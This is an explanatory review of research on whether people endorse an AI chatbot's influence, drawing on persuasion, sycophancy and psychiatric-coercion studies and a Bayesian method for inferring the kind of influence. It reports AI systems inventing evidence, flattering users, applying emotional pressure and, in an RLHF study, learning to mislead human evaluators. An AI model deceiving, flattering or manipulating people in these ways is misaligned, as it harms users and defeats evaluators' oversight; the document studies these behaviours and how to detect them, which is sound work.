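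Accuracy doesn't always make an AI less persuasive. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the results with those for the same model when it was allowed to invent evidence.

| | Permission to invent evidence | Instructions to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for a theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
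| Rise in belief | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| False claims when arguing against a theory | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Fall in belief | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction made the AI much less persuasive when it argued for the theories, but not detectably less persuasive when it argued against them. This is partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate information.

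Even so, an AI can mislead people through its choice of true statements, as Jones and Bergen noted. They looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims for a theory were most accurate, and belief in the theories still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. An evaluator who checked each sentence would find little wrong with such a conversation, and the person might also accept its influence if a debrief covered only false claims. To judge the influence properly, both would need to know what the AI had left out.

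### Do people notice when an assistant is wrong?

If people could tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice, their ratings would be a reasonable guide to accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students five conversations with an assistant, each about a science or logic question with two possible answers. For the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth was a question the student had been very unsure about, and the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer.

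In one experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In another, they didn't. About 125 students took part in each.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the answers** | | | |
| Adopted the assistant's fifth answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| How often it was incorrect (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Would follow its advice in real life (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
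| **Students did not learn the answers** | | | |
| Adopted the assistant's fifth answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| How often it was incorrect (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow its advice in real life (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Students who didn't learn the answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had always been right. Their ratings reflected accuracy slightly better. The students noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes, but couldn't distinguish the one that was right half the time from the one that was always wrong. The differences in whether they said they would follow each assistant's advice in real life could be due to chance.

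A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the answers or not. This time the final question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. When students talked with an assistant that was always wrong, 21% of those who had learned the answers gave up their correct answer, compared with 48% of those who hadn't.

Feedback clearly helps, but people can still follow advice without approving of the adviser. In the first experiment, students who had watched the assistant fail four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its answer to the fifth question. They had little idea of the answer themselves, so they may have thought that poor advice was better than none. A researcher who treated their choices as a sign of endorsement would have concluded that most of them accepted the assistant's influence.

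The results also help explain why ratings can agree with accuracy in some settings but not others. The shoppers who tested Liang and colleagues' chatbots lowered their ratings of the worse one only after they learned whether their purchases were suitable. Nadia can check her interest rate on a bank statement, but she may never learn whether a chatbot was right about why her sister was angry.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on a poor stand-in for correctness learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On one task, the models gave correct answers with unconvincing explanations, which left evaluators unsure.

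Knowing that an assistant was wrong doesn't tell people why. Jones and colleagues instructed an assistant to argue for wrong answers, then asked students how likely it was that any false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely that they were deliberate. Students who had seen the assistant fail every time rated honest mistakes 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate falsehoods 5.9. In the third experiment, students who hadn't learned the answers did rate the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive, so they had some sensitivity to deceit. But someone who can't tell a mistake from a lie doesn't yet know what kind of process she is accepting or rejecting, so a debrief has to explain that as well as give the correct answers.

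### Questions with no agreed answer

A fact-check can't determine whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month. For questions like this, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with the effect of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, the organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again.

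The reasoning is that people who change their minds under these conditions mostly do so for reasons they recognise as good. If conversations with an AI shift opinion in the same direction, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable. This standard is closer to a third-party verdict than to a fact-check, because it uses other people's considered opinions in place of those of the person who talked to the AI.

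The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls and recruited 4,088 Americans. Each person talked to one of six models, and a quarter of the participants discussed travel instead of policy. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations about them. The association was significant for proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), and the travel group showed no sign of it. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how closely the changes matched.

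In other respects, the conversations and the polls had different effects. The polls brought opinions closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, but the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused the rise. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

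People rated the six models very differently. They found DeepSeek-V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower ratings than the other models on most questions. Yet the models had similar effects on opinion, so a developer couldn't have used the ratings to tell which model changed people's minds most. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise notes that making people view a message more positively doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. The study may have missed some differences between the models, because with six models and twelve topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

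The benchmark's main limitation as a measure of endorsement is that it compares averages. In the invented example below, four people take part in a deliberative poll, and four others with the same starting opinions talk to a chatbot. Each number is one person's support for a proposal, from 0 to 10.

| | Individual opinions | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 | 2 |
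| After the poll | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| After the chatbot | 4, 4, 7, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |

The average rises by half a point both times, but in the poll two sceptics became more supportive, while the chatbot made two supporters keener. Suppose Nadia is one of those supporters and went from 6 to 7 because the chatbot flattered her or invented a statistic. The average would have risen just as much if it had given her a good argument.

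The benchmark could also count against a change she would endorse. If the chatbot accurately explained how the proposal would affect her own savings, she might move from 6 to 4 while most people in the poll moved the other way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might sometimes influence people better than a poll would. They also point out that similar changes in opinion can come from different mechanisms, and advise against training models to match the polls. The association is across all 65 proposals, so the AI and the poll may still have pushed opinion in opposite directions on some of them.

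A good benchmark result therefore can't show that any particular person's change of opinion was acceptable. To find out whether Nadia's was, researchers could have her talk to the chatbot and then join a deliberative poll on the same proposal. If she kept her new opinion after hearing from people who disagreed with her and questioning experts, that would be much better evidence that she endorsed it, though not that she accepted the chatbot's methods.

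## What have psychology and psychiatry learned from informants who disagree?

For decades, psychologists have compared people's accounts of themselves with other people's accounts of them, and they often find correlations of about 0.25. If a study found a correlation that low between users' ratings of a chatbot's influence and outside readers' verdicts, psychologists would not be very surprised, and the result would not necessarily mean that one of the two measures was useless.

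### How closely do informants agree?

The best-documented comparison comes from children's mental health, where researchers often ask a child, a parent and a teacher to fill in similar questionnaires about the child. In 1987, Achenbach and colleagues combined the results of 119 studies and found low to moderate agreement between informants, according to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues did the same for 341 later studies in *The Validity of the Multi-Informant Approach* (2015). The correlations below come from a summary in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*. That summary also covers studies of one family of questionnaires.

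| Who is compared | Problems | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of informants, 341 studies | All | 0.28 |
| All pairs of informants, 341 studies | Outward, such as aggression | 0.30 |
| All pairs of informants, 341 studies | Inward, such as anxiety | 0.25 |
| Child and parent, one family of questionnaires | All | 0.19 |
| Parent and teacher, one family of questionnaires | All | 0.33 |

Suppose two informants each judge whether a child has more problems than average or fewer. If their scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the share of children they place on the same side is

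1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.28, two informants would agree 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random error explains only part of the disagreement. If both questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for random error would raise the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35.

Informants agree more about a child's problems when the problems are easy to see. They also agree more when they know the child from the same setting, as a mother and father do. Nadia's readers all see the same transcript, so, like the parents, they may agree well with each other without knowing what she thinks. We also expect readers and users to agree more about flattery, which is visible in the transcript, than about private regret.

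The correlations for children probably overstate how well informants would agree about endorsement, though. A parent and a teacher both describe the child's behaviour, whereas Nadia's readers can only judge the influence or guess whether she accepts it.

### Telling meaningful disagreement from error

*Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes two views that psychologists hold of these low correlations. One is that two informants are like a questionnaire with only two questions, so researchers should use more informants. The other is that informants have different perspectives, and each can add something. De Los Reyes and colleagues complain that many researchers say they hold the second view but analyse their data as if they held the first, for example by keeping only what the reports have in common.

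Their alternative, the Operations Triad Model, has three ways to interpret a set of reports. In "Converging Operations", the reports support the same conclusion. In "Diverging Operations", they conflict because the behaviour really varies. For instance, a child might misbehave at home but not at school, and the parent and teacher each report what they see. In "Compensating Operations", the reports conflict because of error or differences in method, so researchers can reasonably combine them or discard a bad one.

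Researchers using the model predict before they collect any data whether the reports will agree, and they decide what will count as agreement. If they predict a meaningful disagreement, they then have to answer three questions:

1. Is each report reliable and valid? For example, researchers might require a reliability of at least 0.70 and a correlation with a third informant's report of something related.
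2. Can they rule out differences in method? Ideally, the informants answer the same questions on the same scale.
3. Does the disagreement itself correspond to some variation in the behaviour?

If any answer is no, they look for error instead. They also can't predict agreement and then call the disagreement meaningful when the prediction fails.

Answering the third question usually requires evidence from outside the informants' reports. In a 2009 study that De Los Reyes and colleagues describe, researchers watched children in a laboratory, sometimes with a parent and sometimes with an unfamiliar examiner. Children whom only the parent had reported as disruptive were more likely to be disruptive with the parent, and those whom only the teacher had reported were more likely to be disruptive with the examiner. Children whom both had reported tended to be disruptive with both adults. Averaging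 the parent's and teacher's scores would have hidden the difference between the first two groups.

Better reporting can increase disagreement. When researchers trained mothers and teenagers to think about specific settings, such as parties, before rating how much the mothers knew about the teenagers' activities, the two groups' answers differed more than without the training. Similarly, users and readers might agree less about AI influence if researchers replaced a vague question about whether it was acceptable with separate questions about the result and the process, because each group would draw on what it knew best.

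To apply the third question to Nadia's chatbot, researchers could randomly decide whether the chatbot earns a commission, and tell users in a debrief but leave it out of the transcripts. Suppose readers' ratings were 0.3 points higher than users' ratings without a commission and 2 points higher with one. The extra 1.7 points would be a meaningful disagreement, because it would come from something only the users knew.

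The model fits some of the four measures better than others. Users and readers can answer the same question on the same seven-point scale, after a debrief and months later. But an accuracy check is not a rating, so a conflict between it and Nadia's opinion would automatically fail the second question. De Los Reyes and colleagues designed the model for informants and left open whether it extends to other comparisons, such as between people's reports of anxiety and their heart rate.

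### Reconstructing what happened

Psychiatric admission is a closer parallel to AI influence, because patients and observers judge an attempt to change what someone does. In *The Validity of Mental Patients’ Accounts of Coercion-Related Behaviors*, Lidz and colleagues (1997) asked whose account of an admission to trust. For each of 171 cases, they combined the medical record with interviews of the patient, the admitting clinician and usually a relative or friend involved in the decision. Coders used these sources to put together a "most plausible factual account" of whether nine things had happened, including persuasion, threats, deception and physical force.

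When the accounts conflicted, the coders followed four rules, in this order:

1. Believe people about their own motives, unless objective evidence contradicts them.
2. Believe an eyewitness over someone reporting second-hand.
3. Prefer the fuller account.
4. Believe several sources over one.

Patients' accounts came closest to the reconstruction on eight of the nine points, and clinicians' accounts came closest on the other, force. Lidz and colleagues suggest that patients may have known more about the events, and often only the patient was present throughout. Even so, the researchers considered no source fully adequate alone.

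This result suggests that a psychiatric patient need not be the least reliable witness, but the method partly guaranteed it. The reconstruction used the patient's interview, and a rule that favours eyewitnesses will usually favour the patient, who was the one person present throughout. A recording of the events would have been a better standard.

Researchers who study chatbots usually have such a recording, so Nadia can't describe what the chatbot wrote any better than they can. A reconstruction could combine the transcript with her account of what she wanted and already believed, and with the company's records of its commission and its instructions to the chatbot.

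Even a good reconstruction can't replace asking people how they experienced the influence. In the same 171 cases, patients felt more coerced when they had faced threats, orders or force, but not when others had only tried to persuade them. Yet these pressures, together with the patient's race, explained only 43% of the variation in how coerced patients felt.

### Accepting the treatment but not the coercion

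One justification for treating people against their will is that they will be glad of it later. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) tested it by interviewing 433 patients within two days of their arrival at two American hospitals. About a third had come involuntarily. The researchers managed to reinterview 62% of the patients roughly a month after discharge, and asked whether they had needed to be in hospital.

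| Answer at admission | Later answered that they had needed hospital | Later answered that they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Needed hospital (198 people) | 189 | 9 |
| Did not need hospital (64 people) | 33 | 31 |

About half of those who had denied needing hospital changed their minds (33 people), compared with 5% of the others (9 people). These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the two groups differ so much in size. Still, we would expect about as many people to move in each direction if patients had answered carelessly at both interviews, and a split of 33 to 9 is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

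Patients' views of the process did not improve. At both interviews they answered four questions about coercion, such as how much control they'd had over the decision, and four about how people had treated them, such as whether the process was fair. The average answers shifted only slightly, towards more coercion and less fairness. Patients' emotional reactions to the admission didn't change either. This makes it less likely that patients accepted the need for treatment just because they were in a better mood, since a better mood should have improved the other answers too.

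Gardner and colleagues conclude that coerced patients did not seem grateful, even if they later thought they had needed the treatment. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks. If the averages cover everyone who came back, the 33 people who changed their minds were only about an eighth of the total. Even if all 33 had lowered their coercion scores by a full point on the five-point scale, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.13, which the study could easily have missed. Comparing those 33 people's own fairness ratings before and after would be more informative.

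The coercion questions are also partly about facts. A patient who now thinks the police were right to bring her in should still answer that someone else made the decision. Fairness ratings are therefore better evidence of whether people accepted the process than coercion ratings are.

Interviews with individual patients support the same distinction. Katsakou and colleagues found that patients with mixed feelings about involuntary admission believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm. But they thought a less coercive alternative, such as care in the community or a shorter voluntary stay, might have worked. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports that many patients acknowledged in retrospect that hospital or involuntary care had been necessary, particularly for their nutrition, but still viewed their time in hospital negatively.

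However, result and process are not completely separate. In Gardner and colleagues' study, among people who denied needing hospital, 20 of the 45 who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't feel coerced. Conversely, according to *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of qualitative studies, whether patients see their treatment as effective may affect how coerced they feel, even in retrospect.

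The two judgements are also correlated across patients at a single time. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* found in a review of earlier research that people who don't believe they need treatment tend to report more coercion. But one judgement can later change while the other doesn't, so a correlation in a single survey doesn't show that one question can stand in for the other.

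### Later approval varies with place and method

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a larger European study, used data from ten countries. Three months after being admitted involuntarily, 63% of 1,353 patients approved of their admission. Approval was 58% among those who had received medication by force and 65% among the rest. It did not clearly differ by whether patients had been physically restrained or secluded. The patients who received forced medication may have differed in other ways, so the medication itself may not explain their lower approval.

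The researchers asked whether it had been right or wrong for the patient to enter hospital. That question doesn't separate the need for care from the use of force, so 63% is hard to interpret as a rate of endorsement.

Approval also varied greatly by place, ranging after three months from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. The patients' diagnoses, symptoms and social circumstances didn't account for the differences between countries. In 22 English hospitals, 40% of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified, although only half of those interviewed at the start took part. If approval of the same broad kind of intervention varies this much, developers should be wary of assuming that a rate of endorsement from one country will hold in another.

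The English patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to think later that their admission was justified. Each extra point of satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied the odds by about 1.27, so a patient who was five points more satisfied had about 3.3 times the odds. Good early care may make people more accepting later, or some people may just give more favourable answers whenever researchers ask.

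Choosing whom to follow up can also create an apparent change of heart. Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers went back only to patients who had strongly objected to their commitment. Extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, even when opinion as a whole hasn't changed. If the average and spread of ratings stay the same,

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

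where r is the correlation between the two occasions. Suppose users rate a chatbot's influence at 5 out of 7 on average, and r is 0.6. People who first gave it a 2 will average 5 + 0.6 × (2 − 5), or 3.2, the next time. A company that contacted only its unhappiest users could mistake this for growing acceptance.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The clearest lesson for AI research is that someone can come to accept a result without accepting the process, so researchers shouldn't count Nadia's satisfaction with the account as forgiveness. Katsakou's interviews suggest also asking whether she would have preferred to reach the same result another way, since an honest recommendation of the same account would have earned her just as much.

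The size and direction of the changes probably don't transfer to chatbot users. The "thank you" theory is about people who refuse at first and accept later, whereas Nadia gave her chatbot a thumbs-up and only afterwards had reason to object. Only 9 of the 198 patients who first agreed that they needed hospital later changed their minds. That doesn't mean few chatbot users will regret following advice, because those patients had not since learned that their doctor earned a commission on each admission.

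The comparison is also complicated by the fact that Nadia wasn't ill. Psychiatrists can argue that a patient's refusal was a symptom and that treatment restored her ability to judge, but Nadia's change of mind is not a recovery. Even if treatment did restore the patient's judgment, her later approval doesn't change the fact that she was coerced, as Gardner and colleagues note, drawing on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer.

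Nobody forced Nadia to move her money, and no court could have ordered her to. A questionnaire about threats and legal orders would therefore miss most of what she might object to. Researchers would have to ask about deception, flattery and undisclosed interests instead.

Finally, patients who are forced into hospital usually know it at the time, which may be why their views of the process changed so little. Nadia didn't know about the commission, so a debrief could quickly change her view of the process, even if she remained just as happy with the account.

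## What does a pattern of disagreement reveal about the kind of influence?

Some kinds of influence might lead Nadia to object to the chatbot's methods but not to the account, while others might worry only the people who check the facts. If each kind tends to produce its own pattern of results, researchers could use the pattern to infer what the chatbot probably did.

To infer the kind of influence from a pattern of disagreement, researchers need to predict which pattern each kind would produce. As in the Operations Triad Model, they should write these predictions down before they see any ratings, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards.

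### Six kinds of influence

Honest argument gives a person accurate, relevant reasons and leaves her free to reject them. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. She then learns little new from a debrief, so all four measures should usually favour the influence, barring honest mistakes and bad luck. The evidence for this comes from studies of beliefs, not endorsement. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people knew beforehand that it would try to. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI within days of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Some but not all analyses found weaker conspiracy beliefs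 one to two months later.

Deception is harder to spot from the person's own ratings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. If the debrief doesn't correct that belief, the person will judge the influence as though the belief were true. Her debrief rating and delayed reflection should then both be favourable, and the accuracy check unfavourable. Observers will object only if they know or suspect the truth.

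True statements can also mislead, so the accuracy check has to test the belief the person ends up with as well as each sentence. The supporting data are approval ratings. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people gave high ratings to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories. Sharma and colleagues found high ratings where users had adopted false beliefs, but not where users regretted their actions.

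Flattery is praise or agreement beyond what the person's ideas deserve. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes it from deception because a flattering reply can be factually accurate and still exaggerate how good something is. Flattery often confirms what the person already thought, so she may have little to regret months later. A debrief may or may not change her view. Nadia, for example, might discount the compliments once she knows that the chatbot gives them to everyone, but still think she made a sensible decision.

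Several studies show that flattery earns approval, at least up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. People found the version that put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet in a separate test where a user kept challenging the chatbot's answers, that version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot and 9% for the most flattering one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments on personal conflicts, people rated flattering replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again.

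More flattery doesn't keep raising approval. Naveed and Fain's two flattering chatbots scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when replies became openly sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) likewise links an excited tone, but not an obsequious one, with positive impressions. Perhaps people like flattery until they notice it. If so, a debrief that points it out should lower their ratings, but none of these studies tested that.

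Emotional pressure uses fear, guilt or urgency to get a decision from a person before she has thought it over. She can often feel it at the time. In the interviews that Smith and colleagues held while designing their warnings, one participant sensed that the agent "was trying to push me" without knowing how. Because the feeling fades and the tactics are visible in the transcript, we would expect both of her own ratings and the observers' verdict to be unfavourable. The accuracy check could be favourable or unfavourable, since people can be pressured into choosing a good option.

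The best data on pressure come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. People may have resented these appeals, or the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

A chatbot can also lead someone to a true conclusion by improper means. For example, it might invent a statistic to convince Nadia that her roof will leak, and the roof does leak. Once she learns that the statistic was invented, she should object to the process but keep the belief. Something similar happened in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the debrief. The models seldom made things up outright, but fewer than one in four people in the main persuasion group noticed any bias.

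Willing deference means knowingly letting the chatbot decide. Sharma and colleagues give the examples of children who defer to their parents and adults who choose relationships in which someone else is in charge. Nothing is hidden from the person, so her own ratings should be favourable. Observers may still worry when they see her hand over one decision after another. The result of the accuracy check depends on how good the chatbot's advice is.

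The table puts these predictions together. They are reasoning about how each kind of influence works, not established findings.

| Kind of influence | Debrief rating | Delayed reflection | Third-party verdict | Accuracy-based judgement | Supporting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable | Some, on beliefs that change and last |
| Deception that the debrief did not correct | Favourable | Favourable until she finds out | Depends on what observers know | Unfavourable | Some, from approval ratings |
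| Flattery | Mixed | Often favourable | Unfavourable if obvious | Either | Several studies, but only of approval |
| Emotional pressure | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Either | Weak, from correlations with belief change |
| True conclusion, improper means | Unfavourable on process, favourable on result | Favourable on result | Unfavourable if observers know the means | Favourable | Indirect, from choices after a debrief |
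| Willing deference | Favourable | Favourable unless it turns out badly | Mixed | Depends on the adviser | Indirect, from approval ratings |

### From a pattern to a probability

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot for the cheapest energy tariff and switches to the one it recommends. He approves of the chatbot's influence after a debrief and again six months later. But readers of the transcript judge the influence unacceptable, and a checker finds a cheaper tariff was available. How likely is it that the chatbot deceived him?

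The answer depends on how common deception is and how often each kind of influence produces these four results. The example uses invented figures and includes only three kinds of influence to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Honest argument | Uncorrected deception | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a favourable debrief rating | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
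| Chance of a favourable delayed reflection | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a favourable third-party verdict | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a favourable accuracy-based judgement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The chance of an unfavourable result is 1 minus the chance of a favourable one. For each kind of influence, the chance of Tom's pattern (two favourable results, then two unfavourable) is

honest argument: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0128

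deception: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.2646

pressure: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0192

Bayes' rule combines these chances with the shares in the first row:

P(kind | results) = P(kind) × P(results | kind) / Σ P(k) × P(results | k)

where the sum runs over all three kinds. It is easier to see with 1,000 conversations. About 40 of the 150 deceptive ones would produce Tom's pattern, along with 10 of the 800 honest ones and 1 of the 50 that used pressure. Deception therefore accounts for about 40 of 51 cases, and its probability rises from 0.15 to about 0.78.

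Tom's two approval ratings have little to do with this rise, because deceived people approve almost as often as people who heard an honest argument (0.7 against 0.8). But a failed accuracy check is nine times as likely after deception as after honest argument, and would raise the probability of deception to 0.57 on its own.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the measures' errors are independent: once we know the kind of influence, one misleading result doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful for Tom's two ratings, because an easy-going person may approve both times whatever happened. If we count them as one, using only the figures for the debrief, the probability of deception is about 0.76. The change is small because his ratings contributed little.

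Overlap between the readers and the checker would matter more. If the readers objected only because they had seen the accuracy check's result, their verdict would add no information, and leaving it out would lower the probability to 0.56.

The probability of deception also depends on the starting shares. For a more trustworthy chatbot, with 90% honest conversations and 5% deceptive ones, it is only 0.51 given the same four results. Researchers would need an independent estimate of these shares, perhaps from a detailed audit of a random sample of conversations.

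Some patterns are much less informative than Tom's. Nadia's debrief rating and accuracy check were unfavourable, while her delayed reflection and the readers' verdict were favourable. With the original figures, this pattern gives deception a probability of 0.51 and honest argument 0.46. Neither label fits her case well, because her chatbot mixed several kinds of influence and the calculation assumes that each conversation contains only one.

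### Other explanations for the same pattern

Random error alone produces plenty of disagreement. With the figures above, an honest argument gets four favourable results only 46% of the time. Before interpreting a pattern, researchers should repeat the measurements with new readers and a second checker, and ask the person a reworded question a few days later. The pattern should mostly persist if it comes from the influence, but often change if it comes from random error.

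Observers probably judge some kinds of influence less consistently than others. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites research in which experts largely agreed that unwarranted praise is sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. Researchers may therefore need more observers to judge subtle agreement than to judge lavish compliments.

A poor debrief is another possible cause. Tom may have approved because nobody told him about the cheaper tariff, or because he didn't take in what the researchers told him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* required participants to pass a comprehension quiz as part of the debrief, which helps with failures to take in the information. The best check for missing information is to tell him exactly what was false and ask again whether he approves.

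Researchers would tell Tom that another tariff was cheaper and ask whether he still accepts how the chatbot led him to his choice. Suppose 80% of people who had been deceived or pressured would now object, compared with 20% of people whose chatbot had made an honest mistake. The probability of deception would then rise from 0.78 to 0.92 if Tom objects and fall to 0.49 if he still approves.

The disclosure should state the facts without arguing about them, because a forceful correction can itself persuade people, as seems to have happened in the conspiracy experiments. Revealing the facts in stages, as *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* did with a chatbot's strategies, would also show which fact changed Tom's mind.

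A debrief can also make people too critical. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour may lead them to agree that it did. To check for this, researchers could give people who had talked to an honest chatbot an equally serious debrief that accurately describes what the chatbot did. If their ratings fell just as much, the debrief itself would be the likely cause.

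Observers may object to the chatbot's conclusion rather than its methods, especially on political subjects. An observer who opposes a carbon tax might find any argument for one manipulative. Researchers can test for this with pairs of transcripts that use the same tactics to support opposite sides. An observer who objects to an appeal to guilt in both transcripts is probably reacting to the appeal itself. If she objects only when the chatbot argues against her own side, her politics better explain the objection. The same test would work when the observer is a language model.

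Selective dropout can distort the pattern of answers for a whole group, and therefore the figures researchers use in the calculation, though it can't change Tom's own answers. Suppose half the people who complete a debrief approve of the influence. If 90% of those who approve answer the follow-up survey but only 50% of those who object do, the survey will find 64% approval even if nobody has changed their mind.

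Even when dropout rates are equal, different kinds of people may have left each group. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 people either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or had none. About 16% of those assigned to an AI dropped out, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions. But people who dislike flattery might have left the sycophantic group while people who dislike criticism left the challenging one. Researchers could check for this by offering a random sample of the dropouts much more money to answer, then comparing their views with those of the people who stayed.

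Events between the two ratings can also create a conflict between them or hide one. If Tom's supplier cuts its prices, he may later rate bad advice favorably. The best check is to ask people who chose the same tariff without a chatbot about their choice at the same two times. If their satisfaction rises as much as Tom's, the price cut probably explains the change. Researchers can also ask Tom what has happened since the first rating, though he may not know which event changed his mind.

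### When two kinds of influence look the same

The four measures cannot distinguish two kinds of influence that produce each pattern of results equally often, no matter how much data is collected. Suppose the example's "deception" category combines deception, which occurs in 10% of conversations, and flattery, which occurs in 5%, and that both have the same chance of producing each result. Given Tom's pattern, the probability of deception is then 0.52 and the probability of flattery is 0.26. Both have become more likely, but deception is still twice as likely as flattery, as it was before the ratings.

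Researchers can often separate such cases by changing the chatbot instead of asking people more questions. They could remove the compliments from a random half of the conversations and leave everything else the same. If fewer people follow the advice in that half, flattery was part of the reason people followed it.

Deception and honest mistakes raise the same difficulty, because they differ in intent. Carroll and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, but suggest looking at whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over someone. In Tom's case, researchers could randomly vary which tariff earns the company a commission. If the chatbot wrongly calls a tariff the cheapest only when that tariff pays a commission, it isn't making an innocent mistake. If it makes the same error whether or not the tariff pays a commission, its price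 list is probably out of date.

Someone who weighed a chatbot's honest argument and someone who willingly let it decide may both produce four favourable results. Researchers could distinguish the two in an experiment where the chatbot recommends an option with weak reasons in some conversations and strong reasons in others. People who defer should follow the recommendation about equally often in both cases, while people who weigh the reasons should follow it less often when the reasons are weak.

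### When the influence reaches every judgement

The hardest case is influence so thorough that it shapes the standards the person uses to judge it. Suppose Nadia talks to a chatbot every day for two years, and it gradually persuades her that she shouldn't make important decisions without it. She reads a complete and accurate debrief and approves of the influence. She approves again a year later, because she now thinks relying on the chatbot is wise.

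Her approval is no evidence against thorough influence. Suppose 1% of people have been influenced this thoroughly and have a 95% chance of approving at each rating, while everyone else heard honest arguments and has an 80% chance. Two approvals then raise the probability of thorough influence from 1% to 1.4%, because thoroughly influenced people approve more often than people who are free to disagree.

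This case is also hard to classify under the usual definitions. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows she is being influenced and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. Nadia knows and assents, but the chatbot helped produce her assent, and the question at issue is whether that makes it less meaningful.

The other two measures may not settle the question. An accuracy check can catch false beliefs about money, but there may be no fact that shows how much Nadia ought to rely on a chatbot. Her stated requirements won't help if she wrote them after the influence began. Outside observers can object, but if they use the same chatbot, it may have influenced them in the same way.

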